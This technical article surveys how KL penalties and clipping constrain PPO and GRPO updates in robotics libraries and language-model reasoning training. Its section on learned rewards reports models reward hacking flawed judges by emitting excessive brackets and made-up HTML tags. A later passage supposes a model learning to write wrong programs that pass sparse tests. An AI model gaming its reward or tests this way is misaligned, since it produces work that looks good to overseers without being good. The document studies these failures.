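The second use is to stop policy updates early. OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo* estimates the divergence before each of up to 80 policy updates, and stops updating the policy on that batch if the estimate exceeds 1.5 times a target of 0.01. It uses the noisier estimate, but averages it over the whole batch of 4,000 environment steps.

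OpenAI's developers added this rule because the new policy can still move too far with clipping alone. A comment in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* likewise says that clipping "is not enough to prevent large update", but the library leaves early stopping off unless the user sets a target. If the user sets one, it applies the same factor of 1.5 but checks each minibatch of 64 samples.

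The two libraries also differ in what an early stop ends. Spinning Up still trains the value network for its full 80 steps. Stable-Baselines3 trains the policy and the value function on one combined loss, so an early stop ends training for both in that round. This could hurt training, since Cobbe and colleagues found that extra passes over a batch help mainly by training the value function.

The better returns that Sun and colleagues got by adding a KL limit to the clip came from a rule of this kind.

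#### Learning-rate control

The third use changes the length of later steps. skrl's *KL Adaptive* describes a scheduler with a KL threshold of 0.008 and two factors, 2 for the divergence and 1.5 for the learning rate:

- if the divergence is above 0.016, divide the learning rate by 1.5;
- if the divergence is below 0.004, multiply the learning rate by 1.5.

The learning rate always stays between 0.000001 and 0.01. Unlike early stopping, this rule also speeds training up when the policy is barely moving.

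Learning-rate control matters most in robotics, where RSL-RL uses it by default. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately small library from ETH Zürich and NVIDIA that many robotics researchers have built on. According to RSL-RL's *Algorithms*, the defaults are a clip range of 0.2, a starting learning rate of 0.001 and a desired KL of 0.01. A training configuration from NVIDIA sets the same three values explicitly. In RSL-RL's description, the loss has clipped policy and value terms and an entropy term, and the KL divergence affects only the learning rate.

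The unclipped runs of Engstrom and colleagues suggest why this can work, since low learning rates did much of the clip's job there.

### One update under each rule

Suppose the two-action policy from earlier starts at 50% for each action, and a round makes two passes over the batch with five gradient steps per pass. Suppose also that each step raises the probability of left by 2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001. Once that probability reaches 60%, clipping removes this state's own gradient, but samples from other states keep pushing the shared parameters in the same direction.

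After four steps, left has a probability of 58% and the divergence is 0.013. The fifth step raises the probability to 60% and the divergence to 0.020, which is above both the early-stopping limit of 0.015 and the learning-rate limit of 0.016. The table assumes the learning-rate rule checks the divergence after each pass.

| Use of KL | Response after the fifth step | Left at the end of the round | Final KL |
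|---|---|---|---|
| Logged diagnostic | Records the value | 70% | 0.087 |
| Early stopping | Takes no more policy steps | 60% | 0.020 |
| Learning-rate control | Cuts the rate from 0.001 to 0.00067 | 66.7% | 0.059 |

Early stopping keeps the current round closest to its limit, but the next round starts with the same step size and may overshoot just as quickly. Learning-rate control lets the current round go further, but cuts the rate again after the second pass, to 0.00044, so the next round starts with steps less than half as long.

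Neither rule moves the policy back toward 50%. A KL penalty does, though at RLlib's starting coefficient its pull at 60% is about 4% as strong as the surrogate's push before the clip took effect. The rules outside the loss can therefore replace a penalty for limiting further movement, but not for reversing it. This would matter on the narrow-band task, where the policy has to recover from a single bad step.

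### Why developers leave the penalty out

The KL penalty was once at least as common as clipping. OpenAI had already presented a version of PPO with an adaptive KL penalty when it announced the clipped objective in 2017. Heess and colleagues used the penalty version that year to train simulated robots in complex environments, in a study that OpenAI's developers describe as large-scale.

OpenAI explained the change in its 2017 announcement, writing that the clipped objective "simplifies the algorithm by removing the KL penalty and need to make adaptive updates". It also reported that the clipped version performed best in its tests on continuous control.

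TensorFlow's developers write that their KL-penalty class is known to perform worse than their clipped class, but that they include it as an important baseline. They cite the original PPO paper, which did not test the clip and the penalty in combination.

Two other reasons seem likely, though the developers of these libraries do not state them. First, the penalty adds a coefficient and a target to tune, although this is close to what OpenAI meant by simplicity. Second, the penalty can require more storage. The clip needs one number per sampled action, its old log-probability, whereas an exact KL divergence needs the old policy's whole action distribution. For Humanoid, with 17 numbers per action, a Gaussian policy has 17 means and 17 standard deviations to store at each step. This takes little memory on modern computers, but it makes the code longer. PyTorch's *KLPENPPOLoss* can estimate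 the divergence from samples when no exact formula exists, which adds one more setting.

Copying probably explains much of the agreement between libraries. Stable-Baselines3 borrows code from Spinning Up and from an earlier version of PPO2, and the clipped class in TF-Agents is an attempt to replicate PPO2. Their shared default may go back to a single decision at OpenAI, so six libraries without a penalty are much weaker evidence than six independent tests.

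Defaults also tend to persist once people depend on them. RLlib's rule for adjusting β differs slightly from the one in the PPO paper. When a user pointed this out, a developer advised against changing it because that might break other users' tuned configurations. The same caution could stop developers from removing RLlib's penalty or adding one to the other libraries, even if they had good reason to.

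The popularity of the clipped default shows that many engineers find it convenient and good enough to keep using. It doesn't show that a penalty would add nothing, because an engineer who accepts the default never runs the comparison. Comparing scores across libraries would not settle the question either, because RLlib and Stable-Baselines3 differ in the clip range (0.3 against 0.2), the learning rate (0.00005 against 0.0003) and the number of passes over each batch (30 against 10), as well as in the penalty.

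## Language models trained without a penalty toward the starting model

Engineers who say they dropped the KL penalty when training a language model usually mean the reference penalty, which keeps the model close to a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. Since 2025, many recipes for reasoning models have left it out. Experiments mostly support omitting it when a program checks the answers, but not when the reward comes from a learned model.

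### What the penalty prevents

Engineers usually train a reward model on responses from the reference policy. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of responses that the reward model scores accurately. Outside that range, the policy may find poor responses that score well.

The penalty works by changing which policy is best. If training subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the expected reward r, the best policy gives each response y a probability of

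π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*.

Suppose the reference model produces a certain nonsensical response once in a million tries, and a flawed reward model scores that response 1 and all others 0. The best policy then depends heavily on the KL penalty coefficient β.

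| β | How often the best policy gives the nonsensical response |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 100% |

The formula also applies to a rare correct proof. With β = 0.1, a model that finds the proof once in a million tries would still give it only 2.2% of the time at the end of training. If the reward is reliable, the penalty therefore makes good responses less frequent without blocking bad ones.

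The penalty is also meant to preserve earlier abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective does not refer to the base model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, all policies that always answer correctly receive the same expected reward, including one whose prose has become unreadable.

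### Why the improvement bound does not depend on it

The TRPO bound compares the new policy only with the old one, not with the reference policy. Removing the reference penalty therefore changes the return that training aims to increase, but not the bound's conditions.

The two penalties are the same only in the first round, when the old policy is the reference model. In later rounds they can conflict. If a model has moved far from its starting point and one update takes it most of the way back, the reference penalty falls and the old-policy penalty rises. The reference penalty would encourage that large step regardless of its effect on the reward.

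Some descriptions blur this difference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the reference penalty similar in spirit to PPO's trust region, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes reward maximisation with a reference penalty as the standard trust-region formulation.

Even in work on GRPO, "KL penalty" can mean a penalty toward the old policy, which generated the batch, rather than toward a reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch and so had no earlier model to use as a reference. Its GRPO baseline combined the clip with an old-policy penalty, and without that penalty, training collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. This is a rare direct test of dropping the old-policy penalty while keeping the clip, and the result favours keeping both, but it is not evidence about the reference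 penalty.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO implementations usually subtract the reference penalty from each token's reward before computing advantages. A token's advantage therefore also reflects the penalties on later tokens, so the model can learn to avoid an opening that leads to unusual text.

GRPO has no value network. It samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the others' are −0.58. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the placement of the penalty as another key difference from PPO. GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss, so each token's penalty acts only on that token's own probability.

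The KL estimate in the loss is easy to get wrong. The simplest estimate is log π(token) − log π_ref(token). It averages to the correct divergence over the model's own samples, but the reference probability is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty has no regularising effect. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, gives a loss of this form, averaged over each response's length. Differentiating this loss as written would not pull the model toward the reference model, although the paper reports that the term limits drift in practice.

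GRPO uses a different estimate, often called k3:

ρ − ln ρ − 1, with ρ = π_ref(token) / π(token)

On fresh samples, the penalty's average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the divergence written in GRPO's objective. The gradient can also be very noisy. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.01%, then ρ is 1,000, and the penalty pushes that token's log-probability up with a weight of 999.

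*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error to a missing probability ratio between the current and old policies. The estimate must be multiplied by this ratio because the tokens come from the old policy. With the correction, the weight in the example drops from 999 to 6.9 on a fresh sample. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same correction and attributes unstable training to the uncorrected estimate.

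How the KL penalty is estimated and where it is applied affect scores. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with β = 0.1 and several versions of the penalty. Every version whose gradient was correct on average beat k3 in the loss. The simple log-ratio in the reward did best on problems like those in training. An experiment that finds GRPO better without its penalty may therefore have removed a badly estimated penalty, and a correctly estimated one might have done less harm.

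### Dropping it when a program checks the answer

Two influential training methods from March 2025 dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, argue that a rule-based check of the answer stays accurate however far the model moves. They add that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

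Neither DAPO nor Dr. GRPO shows how much removing the penalty contributed to its results. DAPO raised a 32B model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. The breakdown of this gain lists five other changes, including a higher upper clip limit and a different way of averaging the loss, but not the removal of the penalty. Dr. GRPO also changed how GRPO averages and scales its loss, and Liu and colleagues set β to zero throughout.

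Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, isolated the effect of the penalty by training a 7B model with PPO on mathematics and reasoning problems with the penalty in the reward, in the loss, or removed. The version without a penalty had the best average on three benchmarks and was the most stable. A poor KL estimate in the loss cannot explain the whole result, because removing the penalty also did better than putting it in the reward. The main recipe makes only one policy update per batch, so clipping never takes effect and cannot explain why that recipe is stable without the penalty.

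Other tests give smaller or less certain benefits:

- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7B model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it.
- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0 in the second stage of training. The penalty pulled the model back until its divergence from the original model was close to zero, and its AIME score stopped improving.
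- *Kevin* (2025), on a model that writes code for graphics processors, found that the reward levelled off with β = 0.001. This is the training reward, which may differ from the quality of the code.

Even β = 0.001 had an effect, which is surprising. By the formula for the best policy, a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds of a response by e^1000, so the penalty should barely matter if training ran to convergence. But these runs stop long before then, and the Skywork experiment used k3, whose occasional very large gradients may make the penalty stronger than β alone would.

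Testing a single value of the KL coefficient β may also mislead. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on an arithmetic game and found that the effect of β was non-monotonic, so a result at 0.001 may not predict the result at 0.01.

### Failures without it on reasoning tasks

A reliable reward removes one reason for the penalty, but training without it can still become unstable. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers. When they removed the penalty in a test on their 104B model, training failed. The software that generated responses and the software that computed updates gave increasingly different probabilities for the same tokens, the responses lost their variety, and the reward crashed. With the penalty, all three stayed stable.

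The algorithm caps each token's weight instead of using PPO's clip, and it never sets a token's gradient to zero. This speeds up learning from rare tokens but makes training less stable. Here the reference penalty may partly limit policy changes, as the clip does in PPO, so the failure is weak evidence about PPO or standard GRPO.

Tang and colleagues dropped the penalty in their second stage because they thought it would restrict exploration. Before that stage, they had retrained the base model on shortened versions of its best reasoning, and when they dropped the penalty they also changed how the loss treats long responses. The second stage was stable, but because of these other changes, that does not show that removing the penalty was harmless by itself.

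*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse. The paper suggests that the type of problem may be responsible.

Sometimes the penalty only limits the damage from training that makes the model worse. *Where to Look* (2026) tested models that have to move to a target viewpoint. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded 24.8% of the time. One form of GRPO lowered this to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with a weaker penalty, β = 0.01.

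The evidence on forgetting is mixed. *APO* (2025) found that a model handling images and text did better without the penalty on a mathematical reasoning benchmark at most points in training, but was consistently worse on general benchmarks and fluctuated more in performance. The 32B model of Hu and colleagues, trained without any KL term, improved from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU and from 55.1% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, both broad tests of knowledge. Those tests use the kind of reasoning the model was trained on, so they could miss losses in other abilities, such as writing.

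### Learned rewards and language-model judges

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison across types of reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds: a rule that checked the answer and its format, a score from a small language model judge that could see the correct answer, and a reward model trained on preferences. They used one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

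The first four rows below give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other rows give the percentage of responses to general instructions that a separate language model preferred to a reference answer.

| Reward in training | Model size | Before training | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 44.2 | 52.1 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.4 | 72.9 |
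| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 24.2 | 20.7 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 55.5 | 1.9 |
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 27.6 | 21.7 |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 52.8 | 44.2 |

With the rule, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. With a judge or a reward model, training with the penalty gave better results in every row. The worst failure was the 1.5B model with a judge, which ended far below its starting accuracy. In runs of this kind, the researchers saw models add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge wrongly gave these outputs high scores.

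The gap for the 0.5B model with a judge is less certain because it is within the spread of the model's three seeds. In the reward-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run when its results on the training prompts were best, which probably hid some of the damage from longer training without a penalty.

These results show that training on a flawed reward needs some safeguard, though not necessarily the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the size of the policy gradient instead, which steers training away from policies whose score would drop sharply if they changed slightly. Their method beat the KL penalty in all seven rows, for example by 67.8% to 55.5% for the 1.5B model with a judge. They searched for the best strength of each method, but they had more reason to make their own succeed.

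Doubts about the penalty predate reasoning models. Ackermann and colleagues cite work on over-optimisation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in 2022, to support the claim that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. Researchers can measure it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training a smaller one to imitate it.

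#### Moving the reference

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. According to Ackermann and colleagues, ProRL did this when the reward stagnated, to stop the penalty from dominating the objective. The penalty also dominated the objective for the Skywork model that drifted back to its starting point, and resetting the reference might have solved this without removing the penalty.

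Ackermann and colleagues tested resets at fixed intervals on a summarisation task with a gold reward model. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1B model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5B model, but made almost no difference for a 1.5B model. On the general instructions in the table, resets did slightly better than the fixed penalty for the smallest model and worse for the other two.

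In theory, resets resemble a weaker penalty. Each reset multiplies the best policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so a run with i successive reference models has the same best policy as a single run with β/i. Yet no fixed β matched the resets on the summarisation task. The researchers think the reward model is more accurate on the policies produced by long training between resets. If the reference were reset after every batch, it would always be the old policy, and the term would become the old-policy penalty.

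#### Checks that make mistakes

A program's verdict can also be wrong, especially on code, where tests cover only some cases. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with an unreliable check. The outcome depends on

J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

Errors mainly slow learning when J is positive, but training makes the model worse when J is negative. Experiments on Python problems with artificial errors showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

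Suppose a set of tests passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these rates, is then 0.6, and the model should improve. Rad and colleagues note that the rates may change as the model trains. If it learned to write wrong programs that pass 95% of the time, J would fall to −0.05. A reference penalty could slow this change, because such programs would be rare under the starting model. The case for removing the penalty is therefore stronger for mathematics problems with a single short answer than for code with sparse tests.

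### What recent training reports do

In 2025, some teams dropped the penalty and others kept it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the recipes without the penalty. It lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it and also reported large gains. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

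Some 2026 projects on specialised tasks keep the KL penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* uses it to prevent language degradation, format drift and "exploitative outputs". *ReviewGuard*, which trains a model to help with peer review, sets the penalty coefficient to 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. That project wants reviews to reflect long-term scientific impact, which is much harder to check than the numerical answer to a calculation.

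DeepSeek-V3.2's training combines rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with a reward model for general requests. The objective keeps the KL penalty, but according to the model's report, different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics.

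## Clipping as the only limit on updates in language-model training

A robot policy usually picks a few numbers at each step, whereas a language model picks one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and may do so thousands of times before it receives a reward. The responses it learns from may also come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. Training with clipping alone has still produced strong models under these conditions, but it tends to fail when each batch is reused many times, or when the software that generates the responses and the software that trains the model compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

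### Two tokens under one clip range

If ε is 0.2 and a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81. This is inside the clip range, so the sample keeps its full gradient even though 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. If another token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100. With a positive advantage, the clip removes that sample's gradient, although only 0.1% of the probability has moved.

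Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use changes like these in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* to argue that the ratio is a poor measure of drift in language models. The clip applies only to the sampled token's ratio, which, in a large vocabulary of mostly rare tokens, depends heavily on how probable the token was before the update.

KL divergence ranks the two changes in the opposite order. If the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, the divergence from the old policy is about 0.18 for the common token and 0.0009 for the rare one. An exact old-policy KL penalty would therefore be about 190 times as large for the common token's change, which the clip does not affect.

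Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, replaces the clip with a limit on divergence. In its simplest form, it removes a sample's gradient once the token's probability has moved by more than a fixed amount δ in the direction given by the sign of the advantage. The table compares the clip with this rule at δ = 0.15.

| Old probability | Range under the clip, ε = 0.2 | Range under DPPO, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
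| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000008 to 0.000012 | 0 to 0.15 |

The clip and DPPO's rule are fairly similar for common tokens. A 20% fall in probability is at most 20 percentage points, so the clip always acts by the time a token's probability has fallen that many points. For very rare tokens, DPPO allows a rise thousands of times larger than the clip does. The clip's main fault in this comparison is that it limits rare tokens too tightly, and its loose limit on common tokens is a smaller problem.

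An experiment on a 1.7B model supports this. Qi and colleagues switched the clip off for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and the model learned substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs lost variety.

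### Output length and the improvement bound

Language-model training usually has no discounting, so in the TRPO bound the number of tokens T takes the place of the horizon 1/(1−γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the classical limit on the surrogate's error:

error ≤ 2T(T−1) · (max TV)² ≤ T(T−1) · max KL

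Both maxima are over every context the model could reach. The limit includes the factor T(T−1) because a change at one token changes the context for every later token. Doubling the length of a response therefore roughly quadruples the limit. With a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, the limit grows as follows.

| Tokens in the response | Limit on the surrogate's error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
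| 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 |
| 32,768 | 107,000 |

The true reward can't change by more than 1, so the bound is useless beyond about 100 tokens. To keep the bound below 1 at 4,096 tokens, the total variation distance would have to stay below 0.00017 in every context. Even if every probability ratio stays within 20% of 1, the distance can reach 0.1.

Li and colleagues derive tighter error bounds, including one that uses the divergence between the two policies over whole responses to limit how far the distribution of contexts can shift. This bound grows in proportion to the response length T instead of T². If the whole-response KL divergence is 0.01, the bound at 4,096 tokens drops from 1,677 to 8.2, and further assumptions about total variation reduce it to 4.1. Even then, improvement is guaranteed only if the surrogate's predicted gain is above 4.1, although the true gain can't exceed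 1. Li and colleagues nevertheless call such guarantees non-vacuous.

Qi and colleagues prove another bound that avoids the maximum over contexts. It subtracts a penalty from the surrogate's gain equal to four times the largest reward, multiplied by the expected sum of the total variation distances over a response. The gain is at most twice the largest reward times the same sum, so the penalty is always at least double the gain. The bound can therefore limit the possible loss but can never show an improvement.

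The theoretical guarantees for both a KL penalty and clipping therefore weaken as outputs get longer. For a response of several thousand tokens, neither has a guarantee at any strength that allows useful learning.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

Language-model training normally uses two programs. An inference engine writes the responses quickly, and a separate training program computes the gradients. Li and colleagues describe three reasons why the two can assign different probabilities to the same token:

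- They add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so their rounding errors differ.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the token passes through. One program may then give a token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001.
- In distributed training, the sampler may still be using parameters from several updates ago.

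When the sampling and training programs compute different probabilities for the same token, the ratio can start a round far outside the clip range instead of at 1. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900 before any update on the batch. If the advantage is negative, the minimum in L^CLIP selects the unclipped term, so the token's gradient gets a weight of 900.

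In ordinary PPO, that rule returns a bad action to its earlier, lower probability. Here the policy has not changed, and a numerical difference causes a very large update. A batch of long responses contains millions of sampled tokens, so even tokens with a probability of 0.001 are likely to appear in it.

Qi and colleagues measured this mismatch on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using identical parameters in both programs. The probability ratios varied widely for rare tokens, while the absolute differences in probability were much steadier. This is another reason to measure drift by how much probability moves.

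### The policy that samples and the policy that anchors

The old policy has two functions in PPO. Its probabilities correct for the fact that another policy collected the data, and it is also the point that the update has to stay near. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, gave these functions to two separate policies. The behavior policy is the one that sampled the data, and the proximal policy is the one that anchors the update. The KL-penalised objective becomes

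E[ (π_new / π_behav) · A − β · KL(π_prox ‖ π_new) ]

and the clipped objective becomes

E[ (π_prox / π_behav) · min( r · A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ) ], with r = π_new / π_prox

For example, suppose the behavior policy gave a good action a probability of 0.40, a more recent policy gives it 0.50, and the policy in training gives it 0.58. The ratio of the training policy to the behavior policy is 1.45, and clipping on that ratio stops the update. The ratio to the recent policy is only 1.16, so clipping on that ratio lets the update continue, with a weight of 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 to correct for the data having come from the behavior policy.

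Hilton and colleagues tested this on the 16 Procgen games by delaying training on each batch by a set number of rounds. Even short delays made training very unstable when they used the recent policy for both functions, and slowed learning when they used the behavior policy for both. When they used a different policy for each function, performance fell only slightly until the data was about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 environment steps.

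They conclude that the anchor's age matters and that the anchor need not be the policy that collected the data. On this view, the clip and the KL penalty work mainly by limiting how fast the policy changes. The usual explanation, that they keep the policy within the region where its data can be used to predict performance, would then be slightly wrong.

Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for language models and recommend anchoring the update to the old probabilities that the sampler recorded. Many training programs instead recompute those probabilities with the training software and use the recomputed values as the anchor. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable version of DPPO to the recomputed values, the mismatch between the sampler and the training software grew and performance collapsed. Using the recorded probabilities also reduces training compute by about 25%.

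The two results may differ because the gap between the policies had different causes. In the Procgen experiments, the gap came from a fixed number of recent updates. In the language-model experiment, the policies had the same parameters, and the gap came from the software. An anchor computed by the training software doesn't reflect the gap caused by software, so nothing stops that gap from growing. Hilton and colleagues also found that anchoring to the behavior policy helped stabilize training when the data was very old.

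### How training with the clip alone breaks down

As early as 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues identified constraints on the policy as the key factor in making PPO work for dialogue models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They found that adjusting the clip did not stabilize training the way a KL penalty did. However, they used the reference KL penalty, so its success is only indirect evidence about a penalty toward the old policy.

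Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) tested clipping under heavier reuse of data in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, with no reference penalty, making 1 to 16 passes over each batch. GRPO with clipping became unstable at around 8 passes, and most configurations had collapsed by 16.

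CFPO replaces the clip with the quadratic ratio penalty from Simple Policy Optimization (SPO). It reached similar accuracy on most tests, though it learned more slowly at first and did worse on GSM8K with two of the three model sizes. Training stayed stable for longer, but the 1.5B and 7B models still broke down at 16 passes.

Çağatan and colleagues found that reusing old responses did more harm than splitting a fresh batch into several updates. They split batches into as many as eight parts, and training did not collapse. Clipped GRPO could also withstand four passes over each batch without splitting, but training sometimes collapsed when they combined the two. Engineers can therefore avoid much of the problem by making only one or two passes.

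They also trained an 8B Llama model using a learned reward model, with and without the reference penalty. The table shows percent accuracy on a test of following exact instructions and average percent accuracy across six general tests.

| Objective | Reference penalty | Exact instructions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clip | Yes | 47.0 | 53.1 |
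| Clip | No | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Quadratic penalty | Yes | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Quadratic penalty | No | 54.2 | 57.2 |

Replacing the clip with the quadratic penalty preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than adding the reference penalty did. This is surprising, because the quadratic penalty doesn't directly limit the total distance from the starting model. Smaller updates may produce fewer side effects on the way to the same reward. All four trained versions scored similarly on Arena-Hard, a test of preferred responses, so the quadratic penalty didn't preserve abilities simply by preventing learning.

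#### Training without any limit

On robot tasks, a low learning rate could replace much of the clip's effect. Language-model training already uses very low rates, often around 0.000001, but Qi and colleagues found that this was not enough to keep training stable. They trained a 1.5B model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve all of them. Without another limit on updates, the gap between the sampling and training programs kept growing until performance collapsed.

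To find the updates responsible, they started from the unlimited version and blocked only tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. These tokens made up no more than 0.5% of updates, yet blocking them was enough to stabilise training. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training was no longer stable.

This experiment shows that training needs some limit, but it is weak evidence against the clip. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, well below the clip's lower limit of 0.8. The ordinary clip would therefore have blocked all the harmful updates too, if it used the sampler's recorded probabilities.

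### Limiting the amount of probability moved

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with clipped GRPO in five larger configurations, four of them based on a 30B mixture-of-experts model. DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores on AIME problems. Clipped GRPO was unstable on the 30B model that had already been trained for reasoning. Both methods used the sampler's recorded probabilities as the anchor, so the choice of anchor doesn't explain the difference.

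Computing an exact divergence for a response of 4,096 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 requires about 410 million probabilities from the old policy. The simple form of DPPO needs only the sampled token's probability and treats all other tokens as a single alternative. A version that tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

DPPO has one of the clip's weaknesses, because it removes a sample's gradient without pulling the policy back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, add that pull. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent tests of the idea. The new method, DRPO, maximises

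E[ r · A − |A|/(2δ) · π_old · (r − 1)² ]

where π_old is the old probability of the sampled token. Without that factor, this is SPO's objective. When an update has moved a token in the direction its advantage favours, DRPO multiplies the token's usual gradient by

1 − |π_new − π_old| / δ

With δ = 0.15, the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 has a multiplier of −0.27 if its advantage is negative, so the gradient reverses and raises its probability. The token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a multiplier of 0.99, so its gradient is almost unchanged. Under SPO with ε = 0.2, its multiplier would be −494. Rare tokens matter in practice because 7.8% of the tokens that a 30B model sampled had a probability of 1% or less.

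Yao and colleagues trained four models in six settings, including two with low-precision arithmetic, which increases the mismatch between the programs. DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in every setting. Clipped GRPO and SPO were generally unstable and often collapsed at low precision. Training with no limit did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three; in one of these, a 4B model fell from 25% to 17%.

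The reason for DRPO's success is less certain than its results. The paper lists δ as 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so with that value the multiplier above would never drop below 0.92 and the gradient would never reverse. The listed number may be a coefficient, not the threshold in the formula. In another test, applying the penalty only to tokens beyond DPPO's limit worked about as well as applying it everywhere, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from pulling tokens back after they overshoot the limit.

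#### A plain KL penalty toward the old policy

Yao and colleagues also replaced the clip with an ordinary old-policy KL penalty, which did worse than DRPO in all six settings. This result counts against restoring the penalty in its simplest form, but it leaves two possibilities open.

First, the penalty used only the sampled token's log-ratio. An exact KL divergence would penalize the common token's change far more than the rare one's, but the one-sample estimate is again sensitive to rare tokens. Second, Yao and colleagues took the penalty's strength from DRPO. They tuned a related KL penalty, but only on the 1.5B model. They also did not combine the plain penalty with the clip.

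*TROLL* (2025) enforces a KL limit more directly. For each token, it replaces the model's output distribution with the closest one within a set KL divergence of the old distribution. Yao and colleagues object that this requires solving an optimisation problem at every token.

### Discarding whole responses

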